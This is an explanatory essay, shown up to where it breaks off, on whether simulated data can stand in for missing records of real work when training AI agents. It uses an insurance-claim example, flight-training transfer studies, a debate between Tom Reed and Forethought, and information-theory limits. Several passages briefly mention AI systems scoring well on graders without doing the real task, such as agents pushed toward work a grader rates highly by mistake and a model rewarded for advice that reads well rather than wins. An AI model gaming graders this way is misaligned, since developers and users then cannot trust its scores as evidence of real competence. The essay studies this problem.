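# Can simulated data replace missing records of real work in training AI?

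## Which records of work are missing, and what simulated data is

Simulated data, usually called synthetic data in the industry, is training material for AI that comes from a computer program or an AI model rather than from people doing real work. It can include invented documents, invented customers, a mock office computer system, or grades that one model gives to another model's work. Developers use it where real examples are scarce. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, generated synthetic data partly to fill out subjects, languages and tasks that lacked specialised material, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026).

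Missing records matter because AI systems have become good at the work that people have documented in detail. Programming is the clearest case. Programmers have put billions of lines of code online, along with successive versions, discussions of what went wrong, and tests that show whether a program works. Most paid work leaves much less detailed records. People disagree about whether simulation can make up the difference, and the argument is hard to follow because "data" and "replace" can each mean several things.

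### How a language model learns

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers that turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next word or word fragment (a "token"). In the first phase of training, the developer runs the model over existing text and, at each point, adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. OpenAI says it used more than 10 trillion tokens of text for this phase of GPT-5.5's training. A model trained this way on insurance handbooks and court judgments can discuss an exclusion clause, although nobody has taught it to settle a claim.

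Developers then train the model further, which is called post-training. In one method, imitation, people or a stronger "teacher" model produce worked examples of a task from start to finish, and the developer trains the model to predict those examples token by token. Agents are models that work through a task in steps, using tools and responding to the results. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes teacher-written examples as the traditional way to train them.

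Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples. The model makes several attempts at the same task, a grader scores each one, and the developer adjusts the model so that the steps in the better attempts become more likely. In one common version, group relative policy optimisation, the weight of each attempt in that adjustment is:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

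Suppose one of four attempts at a task passes and scores 1, while the other three score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the pass has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on tasks of the right difficulty and a grader that distinguishes good work from bad. It also needs an environment, which is the software, files and people that respond to the agent's actions. These requirements have become more important because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

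### What a record of work could hold

Suppose a homeowner reports to a clerk at an insurance company that a pipe burst under the kitchen sink, and asks for £14,000. A complete task record, the data showing how the clerk handled the claim, would have four parts.

A complete record of a home insurance claim would begin with the file as the clerk received it: the policy, the claim form, some photographs, a plumber's invoice and a builder's estimate. It would then show the clerk's steps. The clerk checks that the policy was in force on the day, notices old staining in one photograph, suspects a slow leak (which the policy excludes), telephones the plumber, and asks a colleague how the company treated a similar case. The decision is a letter offering £9,200, with reasons. The record would also include the outcome, known months later: whether the homeowner accepted or appealed, what the builder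 finally charged, and whether a fraud investigator found the same photographs in another claim.

Insurers keep the starting file and the decision because they need them to run the business. AI developers mostly lack these records because they are private. The records contain customers' personal details, and a competitor could learn from them how the firm settles claims. *Data for Agents* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, says that the most useful data often sits inside organisations that cannot or will not release it, though NVIDIA publishes synthetic datasets and so has an interest in saying this. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the same reluctance. It says that AI companies currently win corporate customers by promising never to train on their data, although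 some company records are traded.

The steps, by contrast, are missing because nobody wrote them down. A claims system may log when the clerk opened the file and which fields she changed, but not that she glanced at the stain or why she picked up the telephone. Similarly, Forethought notes that a developer may have plenty of finished financial models in Excel but no record of how analysts built them. Recording people at work would help. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of recorded experience. Skills specific to one position would take longer, since the AI would have to shadow the one person who holds it. Even then, a recording of what the clerk did is not always enough to reconstruct what she was thinking.

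Outcomes come late and often end up in someone else's files. They also show only what followed from the choice that was made, so the insurer that offered £9,200 never learns what would have happened if it had paid in full. A programmer, by contrast, can test code in seconds and run the same test on a different version.

How much each missing record matters depends on the training method. Imitation needs the starting file, the steps and the decision together. Reinforcement learning doesn't need recorded steps, because the model generates its own. But it does need many starting files, something that replies when the agent contacts the plumber, and a grader to use in place of an outcome that is months away.

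Forethought also separates three kinds of shortage and credits the split to the AI researcher Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity means the developer has examples of a given kind but too few of them, such as a couple of hundred burst-pipe claims when training needs many thousands. A shortage of quality means the examples teach the right skill at too low a standard, because hurried juniors wrote the files or all the claims were easy. A shortage of coverage means the data contains no examples of some skill, such as the way an experienced clerk recognises staged damage.

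Coverage looks like the hardest of these for simulation to fix. A model that has seen two hundred burst-pipe claims can readily generate more. But a model that has seen nothing of how clerks detect staged damage has to work the skill out from other knowledge or learn it by trial and error. Trial and error requires a grader that reliably separates staged damage from real damage, and such a grader may be as scarce as the records.

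### Kinds of simulated data

AI agents often can't practice on live work. Li and colleagues cite cost, safety and privacy, and add that nobody can rewind a real environment after a mistake. An insurer, for example, wouldn't let an untrained agent write to ten thousand homeowners to see which letters lead to appeals. Simulation offers several ways around this, which differ in what is made up.

Model-written demonstrations are closest to ordinary training text. One model invents the homeowner's claim, writes out the steps a clerk might take and drafts the letter, and the developer trains another model to imitate all of it. These demonstrations are cheap to produce, but the second model also learns the first one's errors, such as a misreading of the exclusion for slow leaks.

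A coded simulator is a working program with a database behind it. For the burst pipe, engineers would build a mock claims system with tables of policies, payments and correspondence. When the agent changes the sum set aside for the claim, the program saves the new figure and shows it on every later screen. Li and colleagues call this symbolic synthesis and say its strength is reliability. The simulator can't cover anything its builders left out, so if the mock system has no way to contact a plumber, the agent gets no practice in contacting one.

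In a model-run simulator, a language model writes the environment's response to each action. If the agent requests a plumber's report, the model writes one, even if nobody planned for the request. Li and colleagues describe the variety of such "neural" environments as practically unlimited. But nothing guarantees consistency, so the date in the invented report may not match the date on the claim form ten steps earlier. The survey lists combining code and models as a direction for future work.

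A user simulator is a language model that plays a person, such as a homeowner who is upset, has lost the receipts, or lies about when the leak began. Engineers can check a mock database against the specification of the real one, but human behaviour has no specification, so they can check a simulated homeowner only by comparing it with real homeowners.

Model-written grades replace the last part of the record. A grader model scores the letter against a list of criteria (a rubric): the letter cites the right clause, the arithmetic is correct, and the tone is civil. The developer gets a score immediately instead of waiting months for an appeal. Training then pushes the agent towards whatever the grader scores highly, including work it scores highly by mistake.

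Developers freely mix these kinds of data with each other and with real material. NVIDIA says that real workflows, human feedback, model-generated steps and simulated users are becoming intertwined, and recommends that developers document which parts they generated and which they grounded in something real. Public disclosures fall short of that. OpenAI says that it used its own models, including GPT-5.4, to generate synthetic data for GPT-5.5, and that experienced professionals helped create data representing real knowledge work, but it doesn't say how much there was of either.

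Current practice is weakest at checking simulations against reality. Li and colleagues find established methods for testing whether a simulated environment is correct, but much less work on whether it is faithful to what it imitates. Engineers call the resulting drop in an agent's performance from simulation to the real task the simulation-to-reality gap.

### What "substitute" can mean

The strongest position is that simulation can replace real records entirely. A developer would invent the insurer, its policies, its customers and the grades, and the agent trained on them would handle real claims. The models used to invent this data have already learned from a large amount of human writing, some of it about insurance, so "without real records" can only mean without records of the task itself.

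A more modest claim is that simulated data can expand a small set of real records. The developer starts with a few real insurance claims, called seed data, and has a model vary them, for example by substituting a washing machine for a pipe, changing the sum, or using an older policy wording. One real file may yield hundreds of variants. This can relieve a shortage of records, but whether it also covers more kinds of cases depends on what the seed data contains.

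The most modest claim is that simulated practice reduces the number of real records an agent needs afterwards. Forethought frames the question this way because it considers what matters to be how much real-world data an AI system needs to learn a job. It also cautions that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that keeps some human data. Simulation could still reduce the number of real records needed, but this finding is evidence against doing without them.

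### A measure from flight training

Aviation psychologists met the same question decades ago, when they had to decide how many hours in a ground-based simulator could stand in for hours in an aircraft. In 1971 and 1972 Stanley Roscoe of the University of Illinois proposed the transfer effectiveness ratio. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide written for the US Air Force, sets it out in a form equivalent to this:

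transfer effectiveness ratio = (C − X) ÷ S

The ratio is (C − X)/S, the real practice saved per unit of simulator practice. C is the real practice a control group needs to reach a set standard without simulator training. X is the real practice a simulator-trained group needs to reach the same standard, and S is the simulator practice that group had first.

In an invented example, a model needs 10,000 real insurance claim records to reach the standard of a competent clerk. A second copy, trained first on 40,000 simulated claims, needs only 6,000 real ones. The ratio of real claims saved to simulated claims used is (10,000 − 6,000) ÷ 40,000, or 0.1, so each simulated claim saves a tenth of a real one on average. The older measure, percent transfer, would show a 40 per cent saving but leave out the number of simulated claims used. On cost alone, using simulated claims is worthwhile if each costs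 less than a tenth of a real one.

Real records used as seeds to generate simulated ones also count toward X. If the developer made those 40,000 claims by varying 3,000 further real ones, the second copy depends on 9,000 real records in all, and the ratio drops to 0.025. Simulated data has replaced real data altogether only if X is zero with the seeds included.

The ratio also changes with the amount of simulation. In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) randomly assigned student pilots to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer alongside their lessons in a light aircraft. They counted the flight hours each group needed to pass the final check.

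| Hours in trainer | Average flight hours to pass | Flight hours saved | Ratio over all trainer hours | Ratio for the added hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Each of the first three hours in the trainer saved well over an hour in the aircraft, but each of the last four saved about ten minutes. An hour cost $16 in the trainer and $22 in the aircraft, so additional trainer time stopped saving money between the fourth and fifth hour. The groups were small, with 9 to 14 successful students in each, and the averages leave out students who failed. A second measure, the point at which a student's scores crossed a fixed level of proficiency, showed similar savings, but students varied so much that chance could explain the differences between groups.

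One simulator's ratio also doesn't carry over to another. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Military Training*, by Orlansky, String and Chatelier, collected 34 ratios from 22 studies dated 1967 to 1977. The median was 0.48 and the range was −0.4 to 1.9. A negative ratio means that students who had used the simulator needed more time in the aircraft than those who had not.

Simulated insurance claims should cost very little, so a developer could accept a low ratio of real practice saved to simulated practice. A falling ratio is a bigger problem, because if later batches save almost nothing, some real practice will still be needed no matter how many cheap claims the developer simulates. This curve comes from training pilots, and only experiments on AI training can show whether language models follow it too.

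Aviation research also gives a reason not to judge a simulator by how realistic it seems. *Synthetic Flight Training Revisited* (Williges, Roscoe and Williges, 1972) describes a comparison between a cockpit procedures trainer that cost over $100,000 and a plywood mock-up with photographs of the instruments that cost less than $100. The mock-up taught cockpit procedures just as well. Buyers were also paying large sums for simulators that moved, because pilots liked the feel of them, although nobody had shown that the movement improved pilots' flying.

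### Five levels at which to measure success

Any such ratio depends on the standard both groups must reach, and a lenient standard can make almost any simulator seem effective. Williges and colleagues noticed that several studies favouring simulators that move had tested the pilots only in a simulator, never in the air. An AI developer must also choose how to test, and has a wider range of options.

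| Level | What the test would be for the claims agent | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks in the same simulator | New invented claims in the mock system used for training | The agent may have learned the quirks of that system |
| Other artificial tests | Invented claims in a mock system that a different team built | The two systems may share the same simplifications |
| Real software | Test claims in the insurer's actual claims system | The homeowner and the documents may still be invented |
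| Real deliverables judged by professionals | Experienced clerks compare the agent's letters on real claims with letters by colleagues | The judges see the letter and not its consequences |
| Outcomes in use | Appeals, final repair bills, fraud found or missed | Results take months, and other things change meanwhile |

Tests lower in the table measure something closer to what an employer cares about, but that doesn't make them more rigorous. A controlled comparison in real software can be better evidence than a customer's success story. Williges and colleagues found that many early evaluations of flight trainers reported savings in air time without a control group, so they had no objective measure of transfer. Similarly, if an insurer gets fewer appeals after adopting an agent, it can't tell whether the agent caused the drop unless it knows what happened over the same months to similar claims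 that clerks handled without one.

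## The argument over whether missing practice can be simulated

Flight instructors could test what a student had learned in a simulator by putting the student in an aircraft. The argument about simulated practice for AI has moved faster than comparable tests, partly because it began with a broader question than office work. Some researchers expect AI systems to take over AI research, improve their successors inside a data centre, and soon afterwards outdo people at almost everything. An AI that improved this way would have to create most of its own practice, so the forecast depends on how much AI can learn from simulation.

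Tom Reed disputes the forecast in his essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (7 May 2026). He concludes that AI will master most work only through slow and expensive use in the real economy.

### Reed's case, step by step

Reed begins by claiming that AI systems get good at what they practise. As evidence that current systems are uneven, he says a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, yet come nowhere near practising law and still lose at noughts and crosses. He also points to how developers make progress. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes each one as a week's work by one engineer to fix one failure in a leading model. Reed reasons that if practice at one task improved performance on many others, nobody would need to work so narrowly, and AI companies would have demonstrated the wider improvement by now. He is inferring this from what companies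 do and publish, and he admits he may be wrong about how far reinforcement learning generalises. Forethought rejects his conclusion but agrees that reinforcement learning still seems to generalise poorly.

Reed argues that most writing about work describes it, comments on it or gives advice, rather than recording someone doing it. His example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of published strategy. He says Anthropic's model Claude writes persuasively about the game but isn't great at playing it, because training rewarded advice that reads well, whether or not it wins. Programming is the exception because the text is the product of the work.

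One answer is that future systems will learn from far fewer examples, as people do, an ability researchers call sample efficiency. Reed replies that even a huge improvement in sample efficiency would not help if there were no relevant examples to learn from. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to its current standard at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He says developers are now in that position for most tasks.

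He also doubts that sample efficiency has improved much so far, citing *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), which argues that much of the progress people credit to better algorithms came from better data. For example, Qwen3 has almost the same design as the older Llama 2 but gets far better results, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to training data that is larger and much closer to the tasks people test. Readers of his essay countered with figures from a paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which estimated a total gain in training efficiency of 22,000-fold and traced 6,930-fold of it to specific algorithmic advances. But those figures measure how well a model predicts text for a given amount of computation, and one of the paper's authors joined the discussion to warn against using them to draw conclusions about data. Neither set of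 evidence shows how many records a model needs to learn a job.

Reed's point about zero examples holds only for jobs that have no real examples. Burst-pipe claims aren't such a case, since insurers keep the finished files and somebody could film a clerk at work. The point shows that an AI needs some real data about a job, but not how much, or whether a developer could simulate the rest. Reed doubts that a developer could, for two reasons.

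### Grading practice without the real task

Reed argues that a developer who can't observe a real skill can't tell whether simulated practice is improving it. He imagines an AI trying to make its successor better at becoming president of the United States, using only a test of that skill. The successor's score would rise, but nobody would know whether it could win an election. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Even in programming, automatic graders pass many changes that a project's maintainers would reject. Reed makes an exception for programming and some legal, marketing and communications work, because AI companies do that work themselves and see the results.

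For ordinary jobs, this is a reason to check simulated training against reality, which takes far fewer real cases than training does. A random sample of about 400 real claims is enough to estimate an agent's success rate to within five percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, even if the agent trained on millions of invented ones. But if the developer keeps using the same 400 claims to choose between versions of the agent, the estimate becomes less reliable, because the developer is selecting for success on those particular claims. Checking also requires results that arrive reasonably soon. An insurer waits months for appeals, and a presidential election has one winner every four years. Reed's objection is therefore much stronger for rare, slow tasks than for common ones with quick results.

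Forethought argues, on the other side, that setting a hard problem and verifying the answer is easier than solving it. Simulation can help here because whoever invents an insurance claim with staged damage already knows the damage is staged, and can grade the AI's answer without further work. But the grade is useful only if the invented fraud resembles real fraud, and the developer needs real cases to check that.

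### Responses that do not exist until a market produces them

Reed calls his other reason more fundamental and more speculative. Some of the missing data would show how people respond to a new product, price or offer. That data doesn't exist until someone makes the offer, so no company is withholding it. Reed suspects that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't produce it, because the simulator wouldn't have information on what everyone in the market wants and knows. He describes the point as Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, and credits Ludwig von Mises in a footnote with making it first.

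In "Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth" (1920), Mises considers a planned economy in which the state must decide whether to build a railway, and along which route. The planners have to weigh the iron, coal, machinery and labour that the line would use against the transport costs it would save. Money prices allow that comparison, but prices for iron and machinery arise because their owners buy and sell them, so none form where the state owns them all. Mises argues that even if the planners knew exactly which goods people needed most, they would have no way to work out which use of their resources was worth more.

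Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) is about knowledge that exists but is scattered among millions of people. Someone knows that a particular machine stands partly idle, and someone else knows that a cargo ship is about to sail half full. These facts change constantly and lose their value when an office turns them into statistics. Prices let people act on them anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know what caused the shortage.

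These are different obstacles for an AI developer. Scattered knowledge is very hard to collect, but cameras and screen recordings could capture some of it. No recording could capture a trade that hasn't happened, so Mises's argument is closer to the one Reed needs. But it applies to AI only in part, because Mises and Hayek were arguing against a planner who would replace the market, whereas an AI developer works alongside a market that is still running. Homeowners have responded to low settlement offers many times, and a model with access to those records could predict the next response, with some error.

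Reed's argument is strongest for things that no market has seen, such as a new type of policy. A developer would then have to rely on simulated customers, and researchers can measure how accurately these predict what real customers do. Reed also credits the AI researcher Herbie Bradley with the point that using AI may change the work itself. If agents settled claims, homeowners and fraudsters might change what they send in, and old records of clerks' work would become a worse guide.

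### Using simulation to build a better learner

Forethought's reply gives simulation an earlier role, one that doesn't depend on simulating each job well. It rests on the difference between a trained network, which is the set of numbers that training leaves behind, and a learning algorithm, which is the procedure that produced them. Forethought accepts that trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a game-playing system, used the same learning algorithm to master both. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, was first used for text and later for images, sound and the control of robots. Human learning evolved on the savanna, where it helped people hunt, and people now use it to understand string theory.

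Forethought expects AI researchers in a data centre to develop a learning algorithm that gets at least as much from each example as a person does. They would start with some digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics, then test whether the same algorithm could learn very different ones, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software or a government's confusing IT systems. They would also add a few real-world tasks and keep whatever transferred. The system would learn actual jobs from real records only after these steps.

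Forethought's estimate is 1,000 people recorded for four months for each job. That would be plenty of experience for an algorithm that learned as people do, though little for today's algorithms. Covering a thousand different jobs would take a million people, so the plan depends on very large-scale cooperation. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the burst of AI-led research that produced the algorithm.

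Reed doubts that AI researchers could tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test them on. One reader of his essay replied that this would be true only if many algorithms did equally well on every simulated task anyone could devise but very differently on real ones, which the reader thought unlikely. Another pointed out that nobody can yet simulate even a worm with 302 neurons. That is a good objection to claims that a job can be simulated faithfully, but it is weaker here, because tasks used to compare learning algorithms need variety more than realism.

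In Forethought's examples, learning algorithms did move between fields, but each new field supplied plenty of data. AlphaZero could generate its own games of Go because the rules determine who wins. Developers who applied the Transformer to images trained it on enormous image collections. Evolution shaped human learning in the real world among real people, and modern office work takes place in that same setting. None of these examples involves an algorithm that was tuned on invented tasks and then learned a job from a few real records.

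Forethought itself concedes that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved over time, and it is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency. It therefore also considers other routes, including new designs and models that learn from the information they are given as they work. Its caution about synthetic data extends to AI research. Models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invented a successor, a handful of its own papers wouldn't be enough to teach models about it. The AI would have to generate a similarly large and varied body of material, at considerable cost.

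Forethought therefore stops short of claiming that simulated data can fully replace real records. It expects the need for real practice after simulation to become small but not disappear, and its plan uses real records to teach every job. Its claim also depends on a learning algorithm that nobody has built, so it offers little support for training today's models on invented insurance claims.

Reed could accept much of this. He grants that an AI company might build its own factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he counts that as slow, expensive dependence on the real economy. His remaining disagreement with Forethought is mostly about how much real data AI needs and how fast companies can get it. Some readers sided with Forethought on speed, because AI companies seem to get more of their job-specific data by hiring experts than by watching customers use their products.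 If so, companies can collect data before businesses adopt AI. Tom Davidson, who argues Forethought's side in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, expects that "The market economy will find a way." Reed told Transformer that a lack of data would slow progress earlier, because an AI needs data to master AI research. Forethought partly agrees, noting that programming data is abundant but examples of good research judgement are much scarcer.

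### What the builder of a simulator has to know

An older exchange raised the same issue in terms of physics. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee answers a reader, Isaac King. Lee had earlier argued that success at chess is little evidence of ability to solve real problems, because chess has simple rules and no hidden information. King commented that the world also follows fairly simple rules, those of physics, and differs mainly in having vastly more possible moves. Lee takes him to mean that an AI could therefore simulate the world and learn from the simulation, much as AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

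Lee agrees that simulation works for simple physical tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation, and it solved a real Rubik's Cube, though with significant caveats. But Lee argues that gathering real data is often a precondition for a realistic simulation. His main example is Waymo, the driverless car company, which said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Waymo used the real miles to check and correct the simulator.

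He gives a reason for this that applies beyond driving. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so a simulator's builder must decide what to leave out, and that takes knowledge of how rockets fail. Engineers who don't know that sloshing fuel can push a rocket off course will probably leave sloshing out of the simulator. The agent will then practise on rockets that never fail that way. A simulated insurer has the same weakness if its builders have never come across a particular kind of fraud. Some facts can't be worked out from general principles. Lee's example is an invasion of Taiwan, where a planner would need to know how many troops the island has and where they are.

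In the discussion on Understanding AI, a commenter defended simulation with the example of skyscrapers. Engineers use calculations to design a new tower that stands the first time, without building and testing a series of towers. This is a fair response to the claim that each new product needs many physical trials. But the commenter attributed the engineers' success to the large amount of past data they can draw on. Simulation reduced the number of new tests by making good use of old ones, so it still depended on real data, as it does when a developer generates claims from seed records.

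One part of Lee's argument is out of date. He wrote that simulating a police officer directing traffic would require simulating the officer's brain, and he thought AI would face the same difficulty in running companies or negotiating contracts. Language models now imitate people by drawing on what people have written, without simulating brains, though the accuracy of these imitations needs to be measured.

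One of Reed's readers described a case between the two extremes. The reader wanted to train an AI on a task that required slow input from the real world. An AI model wrote a crude simulator in ordinary code, and the reader validated it against the limited real data available. Training against the simulator worked. The story proves little, because the reader attached many caveats and gave no figures, but researchers can properly test the procedure of using a small amount of real data to build and check a simulator, then doing most of the practice inside it.

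### Building practice one job at a time

Reed and Forethought both treat weak generalisation as an obstacle to automating most work. Another view is that developers can work around it. Beren Millidge describes companies paying doctors and other experts to write out examples of their reasoning, and commissioning replicas of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon for agents to practise on. He compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which specialists wrote out their knowledge as explicit rules. He thinks that covering every task this way would be extremely expensive and slow.

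A reader replied that the process might work anyway. Companies would find a valuable skill that their models lack, build data or an environment that teaches it, add that to the next big training run, and repeat. The reader suggested that this could automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models never learned as efficiently as people. The reader also thought that models were already picking up some skills without specific training, citing Claude's progress at Pokémon, and that AI was starting to speed up the building process. The reader gave this view substantial weight but was not sure of it, and asked for an estimate of the cost per job, which the debate lacked.

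The cost depends heavily on that estimate. As a rough calculation, suppose there are 1,000 jobs, current models fail at each in 500 ways, and each failure takes an engineer a week to fix, as Mechanize describes. Fixing them all would take 500,000 weeks, or about 10,000 years of engineering, and cost $3 billion at $300,000 a year. With 25,000 failures per job, it would cost $150 billion. Nobody has published a count that would show which number is closer. Another commenter doubted that counting tasks is the right approach, because an agent might manage each part of a long project without being able to manage the whole.

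Working job by job also requires real information. The experts supply some of it, and engineers often learn what to fix by watching a model fail at real work. But this information can be much cheaper to get than thousands of complete task records, so simulation could be commercially useful even if Reed is right that skills hardly transfer from one job to another.

### Where the predictions differ

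Several of these disagreements are about results that researchers can measure with current systems. Comparing learning algorithms is harder because Forethought's claim is about one that doesn't exist yet. But researchers can already check whether today's training methods rank the same outside simulation as they do in it.

| What to measure | What Reed's argument predicts | What his opponents' arguments predict |
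|---|---|---|
| Success on the real task as simulated practice increases | It levels off while scores in the simulator keep rising | It keeps rising, at least where developers check the simulator against real cases |
| Real records needed after simulated practice | Nearly as many as without it | Far fewer, though not zero |
| Ranking of training methods | Methods that look equally good in simulation differ on real work | Methods that do best across varied simulated tasks also do best on real work |
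| Simulated people's responses to something new | They differ from real people's in ways nobody could have predicted | They come close enough to be useful for training |
| Performance at one job after practice at another | Little improvement | Some improvement, or too little to matter if developers can afford to cover each job separately |

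## What theory says a simulator can add

Reed and Forethought disagree about how much an AI can learn without new data from the real world. Parts of that question have mathematical answers. Information theory gives a limit on what a model can learn from data it generated itself. Reinforcement learning theory gives a limit on how far an agent's score in an imperfect simulator can be from its score on the real task.

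### What processing old data cannot do

The limit from information theory is the data processing inequality. Let W be a fact about the world, X the data a developer has collected, and Y anything a program produces from X, with or without random choices along the way. Then:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can preserve or reduce the data's information about the world, but can't increase it.

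Suppose an insurer entering a new region considers it equally likely that 2 per cent or 10 per cent of claims there involve staged damage, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. If a language model trained on nothing relevant to that rate generates a million claims for the region, and a second model trains on all of them, the insurer will still have one bit of uncertainty, because the share of staged claims in the generated set reflects only the assumptions built into the first model.

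*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to a model that repeatedly generates its own training data and trains on it. Each round depends on the world only through the model from the previous round, so information about the skill the model is meant to acquire can only stay level or fall. The proof covers every training method of this kind, but it stops applying once something from outside enters the cycle, such as new data or a check against the truth.

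### What computation adds

AlphaZero seems to contradict the inequality. It started with the rules of chess and no human games, and became better than any person. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a puzzle for information theory. The rules and training procedure take little space to write down, yet the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces.

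Their explanation is that the classical theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in any position from the rules, so it would learn nothing from practice games. A real player has too little computing power for that calculation, so practice reveals consequences of the rules that the player had no other way to reach.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much such a learner can extract from data, which they call epiplexity. Consider all the programs P that can predict the data X within a fixed computing time, and let P* be the one that minimises this sum:

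length of P in bits + average of log₂(1 ÷ the probability P gives to X)

The second term is the number of bits needed to write down the data using the program's predictions. Epiplexity is the length of P*, which measures the structure in the data. The second term for P* measures what still looks random.

How much structure a simulator produces depends heavily on its details. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the output of cellular automata, simple programs that repeatedly update a row of on-off cells according to the state of each cell and its neighbours. They tested three update rules, and the models had to predict the row after 48 updates. One rule produced such regular patterns that the models soon had nothing left to learn. Another produced results that looked random, and the models made no progress. With the third, the models kept improving as they used more computation.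 An invented insurer could fail in either of the first two ways, by producing claims from a fixed template or by giving them arbitrary outcomes.

Simulated cases can teach a skill that the program writing them doesn't have. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who argues that a model that can predict the culprit's name in a murder mystery must have worked it out from the evidence. The novelist may have picked the culprit first and added the clues later. Finzi and colleagues reproduced this effect by generating sequences from a table of probabilities and hiding part of the table from the model. The model learned to infer the missing entries from the sequence, although the generating program made no such inference. Similarly, an agent that reads an invented file on a staged claim has to infer the fraud from the file, though it learns to spot only the clues that the program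 planted.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to simulated market crises. A risk model can learn even from a simulator with no randomness, because the model is given only the simulated price movements and has to infer the pattern behind them.

Learning more structure from data does not guarantee that a model gains a useful skill. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position written either before or after the moves. The models given the position first learned more structure and were better at judging which side was ahead, but they were no better at finding the best move.

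AlphaZero also had an advantage that simulated office work usually lacks. Its practice games were real games of chess, so it couldn't learn anything false about chess from them. Parts of an insurance claim can be simulated just as accurately. A developer who has the policy wording can generate endless correct examples of whether a policy was in force and how much excess to deduct. But no document sets out how homeowners decide whether to appeal.

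### Selecting among attempts

An independent check can add outside information. Suppose a model drafts eight settlement letters and an experienced clerk marks each as acceptable or not. Each mark carries at most one bit of information about good settlements, but the clerk can mark letters much faster than she could write them.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of checking a system's output with an independent verifier. The task was to recover the hidden rule that generated some data. A system trained only on its own output stayed consistent with itself but hardly improved on new data. With the verifier, accuracy reached 0.990, which was 0.452 higher than without it. The task was artificial and had a definite answer, so the verifier was far more reliable than a judge of settlement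 letters could be.

A model can also gain from checking its own work if, as Forethought argues, checking is easier than solving. Checking makes better use of the information the model already has, though it adds none about the world. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of this on logic puzzles, using versions of Google's Gemma 3 model. A version with 4 billion parameters improved its accuracy by 31.2 per cent relative to its starting accuracy, while a version with 1 billion went only from 7.8 to 8.4 per cent. Models needed a starting accuracy of about 30 per cent, or the errors in their self-generated training signal outweighed the correct parts.

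The gains may also run out. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained on its own verified programs could solve more problems after each of two rounds of training, but the improvement did not compound. A model that rarely detects staged damage is therefore a poor candidate for teaching itself to detect it.

### How simulator errors add up

When the simulator imitates something whose rules nobody knows exactly, its responses will sometimes be wrong. Total variation distance measures this error as the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the real and simulated distributions, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. If 70 per cent of real homeowners accept an offer, 20 per cent appeal and 10 per cent don't reply, and the simulator's figures are 72, 19 and 9, the distance is (2 + 1 + 1)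 ÷ 2, or 2 percentage points.

Now suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the simulator's next response is within a total variation distance of ε of the real one. Imagine running the same agent on a real claim and a simulated one in parallel. As long as the two histories are identical, it is possible to pair the real and simulated responses so that they match with probability at least 1 − ε. A fixed agent that has seen the same history also chooses its next action with the same probabilities, so its choices can match too. After H steps, the histories are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. A correct grader gives identical histories the same verdict. The agent's real and simulated success rates can therefore differ by at most:

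1 − (1 − ε)^H

| Steps in the task | Largest gap if ε is 0.1% | Largest gap if ε is 1% | Largest gap if ε is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 points | 9.6 points | 40.1 points |
| 50 | 4.9 points | 39.5 points | 92.3 points |
| 200 | 18.1 points | 86.6 points | over 99.9 points |

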